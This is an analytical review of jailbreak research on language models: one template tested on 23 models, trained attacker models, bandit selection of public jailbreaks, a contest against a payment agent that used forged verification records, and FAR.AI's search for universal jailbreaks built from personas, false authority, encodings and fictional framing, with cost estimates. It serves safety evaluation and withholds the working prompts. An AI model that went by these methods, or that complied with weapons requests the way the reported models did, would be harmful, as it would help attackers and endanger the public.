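Testers can measure how well a fixed attack transfers by sending the same text to many models and scoring the answers the same way. Since the text doesn't change, any difference in the results comes from the models, their filters or chance.

### One template on 23 models

In 2026 an independent researcher published results from testing one universal template on 23 models from seven providers, but kept the template private. The researcher had written it in September 2025 by adapting a prompt from an unrelated research tool. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. About three days later, it worked on three of the four frontier models the researcher had tried, with no changes for individual models. The researcher then refined it for a few more days to produce the version used in the study.

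The test used 179 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rubric, and only a score of 1 counted as a success. Where the provider allowed it, the researcher ran each model twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with reasoning set to high. The table shows some of the results.

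| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | about 20% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Maverick and all the DeepSeek models also gave perfect-scoring answers to nearly every request. By a 75% threshold, the template was universal on models from at least four developers, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released after the template was written. This is stronger evidence that a fixed template can work across requests, models and versions than anything in the research on GCG suffixes. The results are also evidence that such a template can fail completely on other models.

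Reasoning helped most of the models resist the attacks. Kimi K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. In the 42 cases where Kimi K2.5 still complied, it reasoned for about two and a half times as long as when it refused, sometimes arguing that the information was already public. Reasoning did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used it to work out more detailed harmful answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited only partly, with successful attacks falling from 26 to 19 on the 29 cyber requests. A report that a template "works on Kimi K2.5" could be off by 76 points if it omits the reasoning setting.

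Filters account for some of the zeros. With reasoning on, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for any of the 179 requests, whether or not they were in the template, so the template evidently didn't hide the subject. With reasoning off, the template got 65 requests past the filter, but the model refused them. Filters blocked about half of the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Haiku 4.5 never returned an empty answer, so the model itself probably refused the requests, although a filter can also return a polite refusal.

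Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the plain requests, usually describing the material as public knowledge, and none of the requests in the template. The jailbreak made it more cautious. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a benchmark of public jailbreaks that would register this, because it measures each system with and without the attack:

resilience gap = safe answers to plain requests − safe answers under attack

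where both terms are percentages. If all 15 answers count as unsafe, the gap for Opus 4.6 is 91.6 − 100, or about −8 points.

### Different models, different weak points

The researcher also removed the template's six components one at a time, with reasoning off. Removing one component lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which left the attack almost useless, but by only 49 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the remaining text still succeeded on 47% of requests. Five of the six components mattered on at least one model. The researcher was surprised that the sixth made no noticeable difference on any of them.

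So a text can break two models for partly different reasons. Training a model to recognise the most important component might stop the attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but would stop only about half of it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The template may also have worked on so many models because it combines several techniques, since a model that ignores one can still respond to another. The researcher didn't repeat the removals on the newest models, so nobody knows which components still matter there.

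### How far to trust the 23-model results

One person wrote the template, ran the tests and interpreted the results, which nobody else can check without the template's text. Keeping the template private was reasonable, because it still drew weapons information from several models. The results also come from a single run with one automated judge. A coding agent checked that each configuration with any successes included at least one clear and complete jailbreak, which is a much weaker check than having people label a sample.

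These problems affect intermediate results more than extreme ones. A judge would have to be wrong nearly every time to turn a true 0% into 100%. If a model fails on 0 of 179 requests, and those requests are a random sample of the ones an attacker might send, its true failure rate is probably below 1.7% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/179)). However, counting only answers with a perfect score can understate the failure rate, because it leaves out answers that were incomplete but still dangerous.

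The effect of disclosure is harder to account for. In September 2025, the researcher began reporting the template to developers that had a channel for such reports, and kept testing new models well into 2026. Some developers may have trained their models on the template or added it to a filter. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break in late 2025, but in later tests the Grok models were much more resistant, and their visible reasoning often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before a refusal. The added resistance could be a general improvement or a response to this template, and the results would look the same in either case.

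The researcher refined the template while testing it on a few frontier models from 2025, so a high success rate on a model of that generation may partly reflect fitting to those models rather than transfer. Such fitting can't explain high rates on models released later, since they didn't exist when the template was refined.

### A zero on one text

A second replay makes it hard to believe that the 0% for Opus 4.6 means the model is secure. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary language. They trained it only against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and rewarded it both for attacks that worked and for attacks that differed from its others. Given a request, the attacker model writes a whole series of messages in advance. The testers send these one at a time regardless of how the target answers, so the attacks are still fixed.

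Song and colleagues replayed the scripts unchanged on models that had not been used in the training. The table gives the results for 159 requests from HarmBench. The last column shows what ten attempts would have achieved if every request had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 68.6% | 98.1% | 100% |
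| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 52.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 35.2% | 68% |

Opus 4.6 complied with 21 of the 159 requests in one attempt and with 84 in ten. The attacker model had never been given an answer from Claude. These requests are on average less extreme than the 179 about weapons and cyberattacks, and the judges differ, so the two studies don't measure the same thing. But a model that refuses one jailbreak prompt every time can still be vulnerable to others, including prompts developed on a far smaller model.

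The gap between the last two columns shows that, for some requests, none of the ten scripts worked. The attacker model wrote each script anew for the request, so 52.8% is the reach of a collection of attacks, not of any single text. The attacker model is general-purpose, but none of its scripts is a universal template.

The paper's summary gives a higher figure for Opus 4.6, 71.0% in ten attempts, on a different request set called AdvBench. Song and colleagues trained the attacker on 80% of AdvBench and then tested it on all 520 requests, so most of the test requests were also in its training data. The HarmBench figures are a better guide to how the attacker would perform on new requests.

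Replaying a prompt shows which models are exposed to that particular text, but a model that refuses it isn't necessarily secure. To learn more about the models that refused, testers have to write new attacks for them, as FAR.AI did in its search on four frontier models.

### When the best attack depends on the model

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open models of up to 120 billion parameters. Requests without a jailbreak succeeded 44% of the time on average, which suggests that many of the requests were mild or easily mistaken for legitimate technical questions. One of the strongest public jailbreaks raised the average to 73%, but it succeeded 6% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

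An attacker who knew only the averages would therefore have chosen badly for gpt-oss-20b. Shukla and colleagues automated the choice with multi-armed bandit algorithms. For each practice request, the algorithm picks one of the 70 jailbreaks, tries it on the target, and becomes more likely to pick it again if it works. After about 9,000 practice requests, the algorithm stops updating, and the attacker uses it to choose jailbreaks for 1,239 new requests. On gpt-oss-20b, the best of these algorithms reached a 49% success rate.

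The 43-point difference directly measures how much an attacker gains by choosing among public jailbreaks to suit the model. The practice requests were separate from the test requests, so lucky choices didn't inflate the result. This is one of the largest gaps in the study, and attackers had much less to gain on models where the popular jailbreaks already worked well.

Sending thousands of practice requests to a hosted model is risky because the provider might notice and close the account. Shukla and colleagues found that attackers could often practise on a related model instead. Preferences learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model succeeded on 87% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter version, 2 percentage points less than those learned on the target itself. Similar internal representations could explain this transfer, though the study didn't measure them. Preferences learned on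 Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21% of requests to the hosted model Grok. The team describes that test as preliminary, and the rate varied with the settings and the time of day.

The ranking of whole types of attack can also change from one model to another. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, presented at ICML, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers and, where available, their code. They did this because each paper measures success under its own conditions, as they note in their slides. When the agents copied each paper's set-up, the rebuilt attacks came within 5.7 points of the published success rate on average. The team then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge.

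This test replays the same 30 attack methods across models, but some are adaptive, so the prompts sent to GPT-4 sometimes differed from those sent to GPT-5.1. The table compares six attacks that revise the prompt in response to the target's answers with five that generate many variants independently and keep any that works.

| Type of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Revises the prompt using the target's answers | 71.5% | 26.8% |
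| Tries many independent variants | 45.0% | 50.9% |

Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when the target's refusals contain information the attacker can use. That may be right, but the reversal depends on very few attacks. Two of the five in the bottom row are versions of a single method, and they succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests with GPT-5.1. The five rates add up to about 254.5, so the other three average about 23.5%, slightly below the 26.8% for attacks that use feedback. Without that method, the two types would be roughly level on GPT-5.1 and the ranking wouldn't reverse.

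The results do show that an individual attack's success rate varies widely between models. One of the two versions just mentioned succeeded on every request with Qwen3-14B and on none with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Attacks that put the request into code or another formal structure had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

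A model's average can hide such differences. Of the ten models, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest mean attack success rate, 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked on it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time, which matters far more to an attacker than the mean. A tester who left that attack out would have recorded a mean of about 6.6% and missed the model's most serious weakness.

The ranking of attacks also changes between models in Song and colleagues' results. On AdvBench, with ten attempts each, their attacks had a 71.0% success rate against Opus 4.6, compared with 24.4% for SEMA, an earlier trained attacker. Against GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better, with 26.9% to their 20.0%. Among the successful HarmBench attacks, fictional framing was the most common technique on GPT-5-mini, while asking for instructions in small steps was the most common on Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two models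 shared many weaknesses despite coming from different companies, so fitting an attack to a target doesn't always require starting again for each provider.

### Replaying attacks on a payment agent

The widest replay on recent frontier models comes from *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026). Uchibeke ran a public contest, with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into breaking its payment rules. Uchibeke then replayed the contestants' messages on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. Like a replay of jailbreak prompts, this tests whether fixed text that works on one model works on another, although these attacks aren't jailbreaks in the sense of drawing out harmful help.

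At the three levels of the contest that matter here, the agent was allowed to pay only certain approved recipients. An attack succeeded if the bank's records showed a payment to anybody else, so no judge was needed to decide which attacks had worked.

None of the 2,809 attacks at those levels beat more than five of the 14 models. When Uchibeke sent only the contestant's last message, ten attacks succeeded, each on only one model. With the contestant's full series of messages, 73 attacks beat at least one model: 33 beat one, 28 beat two, eight beat three, three beat four, and one beat five.

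Uchibeke calls this limited transfer, which fairly describes how far each attack reached, but the attacks that worked did so on more models than chance would predict. The full-conversation replays produced 130 successes in about 37,500 tests, a rate of 0.35%. Of the 73 attacks that beat at least one model, 40 (55%) also beat a second. If the successes had been scattered at random over the attacks and models, only about 2% would have done so. Most attacks failed on every model, and the few that succeeded often exploited a weakness that several models shared.

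Nearly all of that sharing comes from one trick. In 103 of the attacks, the contestant's messages included a forged record saying that the bank had already verified the recipient. These attacks account for 111 of the 130 successes. The trick worked at least once on seven of the 14 models. It depended on the earlier messages, since sending the last message alone succeeded only once. The sample therefore contains far fewer than 2,809 independent ideas. Across both kinds of replay, all the successes came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session produced almost half of them.

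Each attack ran once per model in each form, and the answers were somewhat random, so a second run could have added a sixth or seventh model to some attack's total. Provider filters also stopped some messages before they reached the model, mostly on GPT-6 Astra. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the payment check the benchmark was built to evaluate, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's main claim that such a check is needed. The counts of which attack beat which model, however, are public and have little bearing on sales.

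Uchibeke concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching to another model, but would gain no general protection. If attacks rarely work on more than a few models, the new model will have its own weaknesses that the old attacks don't exploit.

### Choosing prompts on some models and testing them on others

When testers use one set of prompts for every model, the way they choose the prompts can distort the results. Suppose they have 10,000 candidate prompts, and each has a 10% chance of working on any given model, purely at random. About 37 will happen to work on at least three of the first four models. If the testers keep those 37 and report results on the same four models, the success rate will be above 75%, but on a fifth model it will be about 10%.

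Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, deal with this by separating the models they use for choosing prompts from those they use for measuring them. The method, JBDistill, works in four steps:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run several existing attack methods on each, using four small open models. This gives a large pool of candidate prompts.
2. Try the candidates on all four of these development models and count how many models each one breaks.
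3. Keep the 500 prompts with the highest counts, breaking ties at random.
4. Send those 500, unchanged, to other models that had no part in the first three steps, and average the success rates.

A prompt that worked on the development models by luck has no advantage in the last step. If the chosen prompts still do better than a random selection from the pool, some of their effectiveness must transfer to new models.

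On the held-out models, the chosen prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for randomly selected ones. All four development models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, while the held-out models included larger ones and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Selection had also improved the transfer of GCG suffixes, but here it didn't use the target model at all.

Part of the 29-point gain came from dropping difficult requests. The 500 chosen prompts covered only 77.5% of the 200 requests, whereas the random selection covered 95%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that goes through the requests in turn and takes the best remaining prompt for each. It covered all 200 requests and succeeded 73.3% of the time. Its 20-point advantage over random selection is a better estimate of how well the wording itself transferred between models.

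Some of the held-out models were larger or newer members of the same families as the development models, and holding out near-copies would be a weak test. Zhang and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the set without any Llama models in development, then again without any Gemma models. The success rate went from 93.8% to 93.6% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from 90.2% to 88.6% on Gemma 2 27B. Similarity between models in the same family therefore explains very little of the result.

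In the same check, prompts chosen because they broke four ordinary open models had a success rate of only 7.0% on Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 with extra training against jailbreaks. The paper's main discussion overlooks this exception when it says that every held-out model had a rate above 60%. Frontier developers now also do a great deal to prepare their models for attacks, so the 81.8% average shouldn't be applied to current systems.

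Testing on separate models also doesn't correct for a faulty judge. If the judge overrates a certain kind of empty answer, the selection will favour prompts that produce such answers, and the same judge will overrate them again on the held-out models. Having people grade a sample of the final results, or scoring the results with a second judge, would reduce this risk.

Each JBDistill prompt contains a particular request, so the set is a collection of fixed attacks, not a universal template. Testing a template would require holding out requests as well as models. The 23-model study has no held-out set among its older models, but the models released after September 2025 serve as one.

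### Fixed jailbreaks in a developer's own tests

Developers replay old attacks on their own new models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts when told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran the set without the public product's filters, so any refusal came from Astra itself rather than from a filter, which is often unclear in replays on hosted systems.

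Astra had high refusal rates throughout the fixed set. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The design of the comparison favours Astra. Suppose two models each refuse half of all attack prompts, and the prompts one refuses are unrelated to the prompts the other refuses. If testers keep only the prompts that broke the first model, it will refuse 0% of them and the second will refuse 50%, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, saying that older models are expected to score lower because the prompts were meant to break them. Astra is probably more robust than Sol, but the gap on prompts aimed at its predecessors doesn't establish by how much.

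A second problem is that a developer that trains a model on attacks from one source and then tests it on more from the same source may be measuring only the model's familiarity with that source. OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, much as JBDistill tests on target models that were not used to build its benchmark. This can show that resistance extends beyond the attacks used in training, but both halves still come from automated attackers that OpenAI built or ran, and people outside the company may try attacks that neither attacker would produce.

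OpenAI also tested Astra with adaptive attackers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks, which is a much harder standard than an average refusal rate. A model that refused 91.5% of attacks, each independently of the others, would refuse ten in a row only about 41% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training, but a persistent attacker could still get unsafe help from it.

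## Systematic search for universal jailbreaks in four frontier models

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is a systematic public search for universal jailbreaks on frontier models. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 fixed attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which were then the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, and none on Claude or GPT.

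### Building 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques

Most jailbreaks combine several tricks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, plus a few they had developed themselves, and sorted them by the role they play in an attack:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document for the model to complete
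- 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, which strengthen the attack but don't contain the request
- 17 transformations, which encode the text or turn it into an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are scripted messages sent after the model's first answer

Each attack has one core strategy and any number of additions, with at most one transformation because models often can't read text that has gone through several. These rules still allow more than 100 million different attacks.

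The team drew 1,000 of them at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) then specified another 500 by hand. The red-teamer also had to cover the core strategies evenly, but could choose the additions, transformations and follow-ups that tend to work. Someone free to refine one excellent strategy 500 times would probably have found stronger attacks, and a different red-teamer might have done better or worse.

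Nobody tuned the expert attacks to a particular model, so they are a useful test of whether one text can break several models. They don't isolate transfer, however, because the red-teamer may well have had experience with earlier versions of these four models.

### Requests, judges and three rounds of testing

The 360 requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves, so an attacker can't make them look innocent just by leaving out the purpose. Two outside specialists reviewed each technical question. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses.

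The team jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, and used it to write the technical questions and the sample answers on which the marking rubrics were based. An attacker could get the same help from DeepSeek, however well the four tested models are guarded.

Timm and colleagues first sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. Almost all the later successes must therefore be due to the attacks.

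Three automated judges, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1. One scored how fully the answer complied, another whether it addressed the actual request, and the third how much of the rubric's harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it reached 0.75 on the first two scores and 0.5 on the third. None of the judges checked whether the instructions would work. Zhu and colleagues found that strong models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, which is some indirect evidence that the instructions would work.

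Running every attack on every request and all four models would have taken 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million prompts. The team used three rounds instead, and decided separately for each model and domain whether an attack went through:

1. Try the attack on eight requests from the domain, and keep it if at least four succeed.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and keep those that succeed on at least 12.
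3. Try the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. Those that succeed on at least 54, or 75%, are universal.

The first round needs only 240,000 prompts and loses few good attacks. An attack that the judges would pass 75% of the time has a 2.7% chance of scoring below four out of eight.

Luck affects the final count more, because an attack only needs to pass in one domain. If the judges would pass an attack 70% of the time in each of four domains, it will reach 54 successes in at least one of them more often than not.

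### How many jailbreaks each model had

The table shows the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Chance can't explain the gap between Grok and Gemini. The 95% intervals for the random attacks are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

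Timm and colleagues report that expert choice found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search. Because the expert pool was half the size, the advantage per attack was larger, at 12 times on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. Many of the expert jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one.

Random and expert attacks exposed largely the same weaknesses, though. The ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini had almost the same ranking by success rate under both kinds of attack (a correlation of 0.93). A random search can evidently show where a model is weak, even if it badly understates how often an expert's attacks would succeed.

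The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed the problem in Grok only for biology. Expert attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give harmful answers. An attack that worked on 40% of requests in every domain would be alarming, but it would not appear in the table. The best evidence that there are few such attacks comes from a check on slightly older models. Reviewers read 100 randomly chosen answers to jailbreak attempts on GPT-5.5 and 100 on Claude Opus 4.7, and in the end classed none as successful. With only 100 answers per model, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

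### Where the filters were

Some differences between the models match differences in filtering. The table shows how often each system blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything, averaged over the two kinds of request.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
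| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain that Google and SpaceXAI filtered heavily, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak on either of their models. This suggests that filtering may have helped, but a filter that catches a plain request may miss a disguised one. Grok's filter, for example, stopped 39% of the plain chemical requests, but attackers could still find universal jailbreaks for chemistry.

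GPT-5.6 Sol's system let nearly every plain chemical request reach the model, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in chemistry. Either the model refused or a later layer, such as an output filter, stopped the answer, so defences other than an input filter can also work.

The test shows almost nothing about Fable 5 itself, because Anthropic's filters blocked every plain request on every try and may have blocked most of the attacks too. Whether the filters or the model stopped an attack makes no difference to an attacker who can only reach the model through Anthropic's service, but it matters for predicting what would happen if the filters failed.

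### How many attacks broke both weaker models

The counts also put a limit on how model-specific the expert attacks can have been. Of the 500, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Those add up to more than 500, so some attacks must appear in both groups:

385 + 231 − 500 = 116

At least 116 expert attacks, or 23%, were therefore universal on both models. The number could be as high as 231. If success on one model were independent of success on the other, the number would be about 178 (385 × 231 / 500).

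An attack could count towards the 116 by being universal for chemistry on Grok and for cyber on Gemini, without being universal for the same requests on both. This can't happen with the broadest attacks, because one that works in three of the five domains on each model must work in at least one of the same domains on both (3 + 3 − 5 = 1).

The same calculation for the random attacks gives 63 + 18 − 1,000, which is negative, so there may be no overlap among them.

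This is good evidence that a fixed attack can be universal on two current models from different companies without being tailored to either. The same attacks were not universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so none of the 1,500 was universal on more than two of the four models. For an attacker using this pool, success depends far more on which model they target than on which attack they choose.

The counts don't show how much an attacker would gain by fitting the attack to the model, because measuring that requires the success rate of each attack on each model. Timm and colleagues expect that tuning the expert set to a particular model or domain would have found more jailbreaks. That seems likely, although there was little room for improvement on Grok, where 77% of the set already worked.

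### Which techniques carried over

To see which techniques helped, the team compared random attacks that included a technique with those that didn't:

lift = success rate of attacks with the technique − success rate of attacks without it

In the random pool, whether an attack includes a given technique is unrelated to which others it includes, so comparing success rates with and without the technique gives a fair estimate of its average contribution. The expert pool doesn't allow this estimate because the red-teamer used the same favourite techniques together. Even in the random pool, a technique that is useless alone but powerful in one particular combination could have a low average.

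Timm and colleagues withhold the operational details of what worked, but they show how much six techniques changed the success rate on Grok and Gemini in each domain. Three raised it consistently across both models and all the domains shown. The other three helped in some combinations of model and domain but not in others. So part of what makes a jailbreak work is shared between these two models and part is specific to one of them. The researcher with the 23-model template found much the same when removing its components one at a time.

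These findings can't be extended to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the comparison covers only the two models with universal jailbreaks. A technique that reliably helps on both of those models may have no effect on a system with better filters.

The red-teamer's choices agreed well with the measurements. The five techniques that appeared far more often in the expert pool than in the random one all had a positive lift, while five that the red-teamer left out had negligible or negative lift. Much of the expert advantage may come from not adding techniques that weaken a good attack, and an attacker could also learn which ones to avoid from a few hundred random trials.

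### What zero out of 1,000 rules out

If a share p of all the possible attacks were universal on a model, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of the attacks in this pool are universal on Fable 5. The same limit applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is well below the 1.8% on Gemini.

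However, the pool contains more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The pool could therefore contain no universal jailbreaks, or hundreds of thousands that random search is unlikely to find. The bound also applies only to combinations of these 67 techniques, not to new techniques or well-written prompts that don't break down into these parts.

The 500 expert attacks don't give a similar bound because they aren't a random sample, but they are still the more impressive result. Attacks of this kind succeeded 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini but never reached the threshold on the other two models, which is hard to explain unless those two have much better safeguards.

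### How strict the 75% bar is

If the judges' average error rates held for every attack, one that measured 75% would, as noted earlier, have a true success rate of about 98%:

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 98%

Here 0.764 is the share of real successes that the judges identified, and 0.023 is the share of failures that they wrongly counted as successes. Both shares differ between domains, so the threshold does too.

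| Domain | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | True rate needed to measure 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | over 100% |
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | over 100% |

A biology attack that worked every time would score only 67% on average, and would reach the threshold by chance about one time in twelve. The lack of biology jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini could therefore be partly due to the judges, but they can't explain all of it, since ten biology attacks did pass on Grok 4.3. Each domain's rates come from only 40 to 60 successful answers, so the last column is approximate.

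There is a more basic reason to doubt the 98%. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, the team picked 400 answers to check so that the judges had passed about half of them. People agreed with 188 of the 194 passes (97%), and found real successes in 58 of the 206 answers that the judges had failed (28%). If those shares held for an attack that measured 75%, its true rate would be

0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.28 ≈ 80%

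The two answers differ because the first assumes that the judges miss a fixed share of the real successes, while the second assumes that a fixed share of the responses they mark as failures are really successes. The labels don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. The bar is stricter than 75% under either one, but perhaps only slightly.

The human labels may also make the judges look slightly more accurate than they are. Reviewers did a second, blind review of only the 84 answers where the first label and the judges disagreed, so any change brought the labels closer to the judges' verdicts. Before that review, the judges' miss rate was 28.5%.

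These errors matter less for comparing models. The miss rates on Gemini and Grok 4.3 were almost the same (24.7% and 23.0%), and no plausible judge error would reduce 385 to zero.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would have to spend. For their headline figure, they divided the amount they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Multiplying by the number of jailbreaks found gives a total spend of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

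Each jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much to find on Gemini, partly because Gemini had 3.5 times fewer jailbreaks and partly because it cost more to test. A company could therefore make its model look more secure on cost per jailbreak just by raising its prices.

Developing a jailbreak for Grok that is universal in at least one domain costs $58. Most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one domain, and none was universal in biology. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain tested.

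The announcement also gives $24 as the cost for cyber, Grok's cheapest domain. A second method in the technical report gives a very different picture. It imagines an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred more, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

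The correction keeps ten versions of one idea from counting as ten separate jailbreaks. On this method, Grok costs $102 for chemistry and $206 for cyber, and Gemini costs $307 for chemistry and $581 for cyber. Grok is still cheaper than Gemini, but cyber, which was Grok's cheapest domain under the first method, is now the most expensive of the four where it had any jailbreaks. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close copies of each other or barely met the threshold, since the second method discounts both. The costs are therefore better for ranking the models than for ranking the domains.

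An attacker saves money by first testing candidate jailbreaks on a few requests. Without this step, the cost for chemistry rises from $102 to $719 on Grok and from $307 to about $3,300 on Gemini.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could only calculate a lower limit on the average cost of finding one, about $14,200. They based this on a success rate of 0.3%, the highest rate consistent with finding none. The limit is the same for both models in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It mainly reflects how much testing the team did, and would roughly double if they tested twice as many attacks and still found none.

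The technical report states this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, if a jailbreak exists. This overstates the result, because the calculation gives a lower bound only on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If one attack in 334 worked, someone who tried 34 of them, at about a tenth of the average cost, would have about a 10% chance of finding one that worked.

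All these figures assume random search and leave out the cost of building the toolkit and the risk that the provider closes the attacker's account. An attacker targeting Grok needs to try about 16 random attacks to find a universal jailbreak, but only 1.3 of the red-teamer's attacks. The figures therefore underestimate the cost for someone starting from nothing and overestimate it for someone with experience and the right tools.

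### What the search left out

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, a category in which they include GCG, because searching against a live target would cost too much with so many attacks and requests.

For GCG, that reason is only partly convincing. The search takes a lot of compute, but a finished suffix is as easy to try as any other fixed text, so the team could have included a few built on open models. They probably wouldn't have changed the counts, given how poorly plain GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the leaderboard provides no evidence about suffixes.

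Leaving out adaptive attacks matters more for the two models that passed. Davies observes that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. Timm and colleagues call the safeguards on these two models "still imperfect".

The test also doesn't measure how well famous public prompts work word for word. To get around patching, the team took the idea behind each prompt and wrote a new version that could carry any request. A moderately careful attacker would do the same, and it keeps the results from depending on which texts a company has blocked. An attacker who instead pastes a prompt from a forum would probably do worse than the random pool on a provider that patches.

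In *Security Stress Test*, low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The leaderboard's first edition covers only hosted American models. An attacker would also consider open models, so $58 is not the lowest price for this kind of help.

The team also tested only chat answers. They didn't let the models use tools or work through a task over many steps, though a serious cyberattacker would probably want to use them that way.

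### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published version 1.0 of a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date defences that stop any known or easily found jailbreak of these types from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. According to the July results, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol meet the standard, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't.

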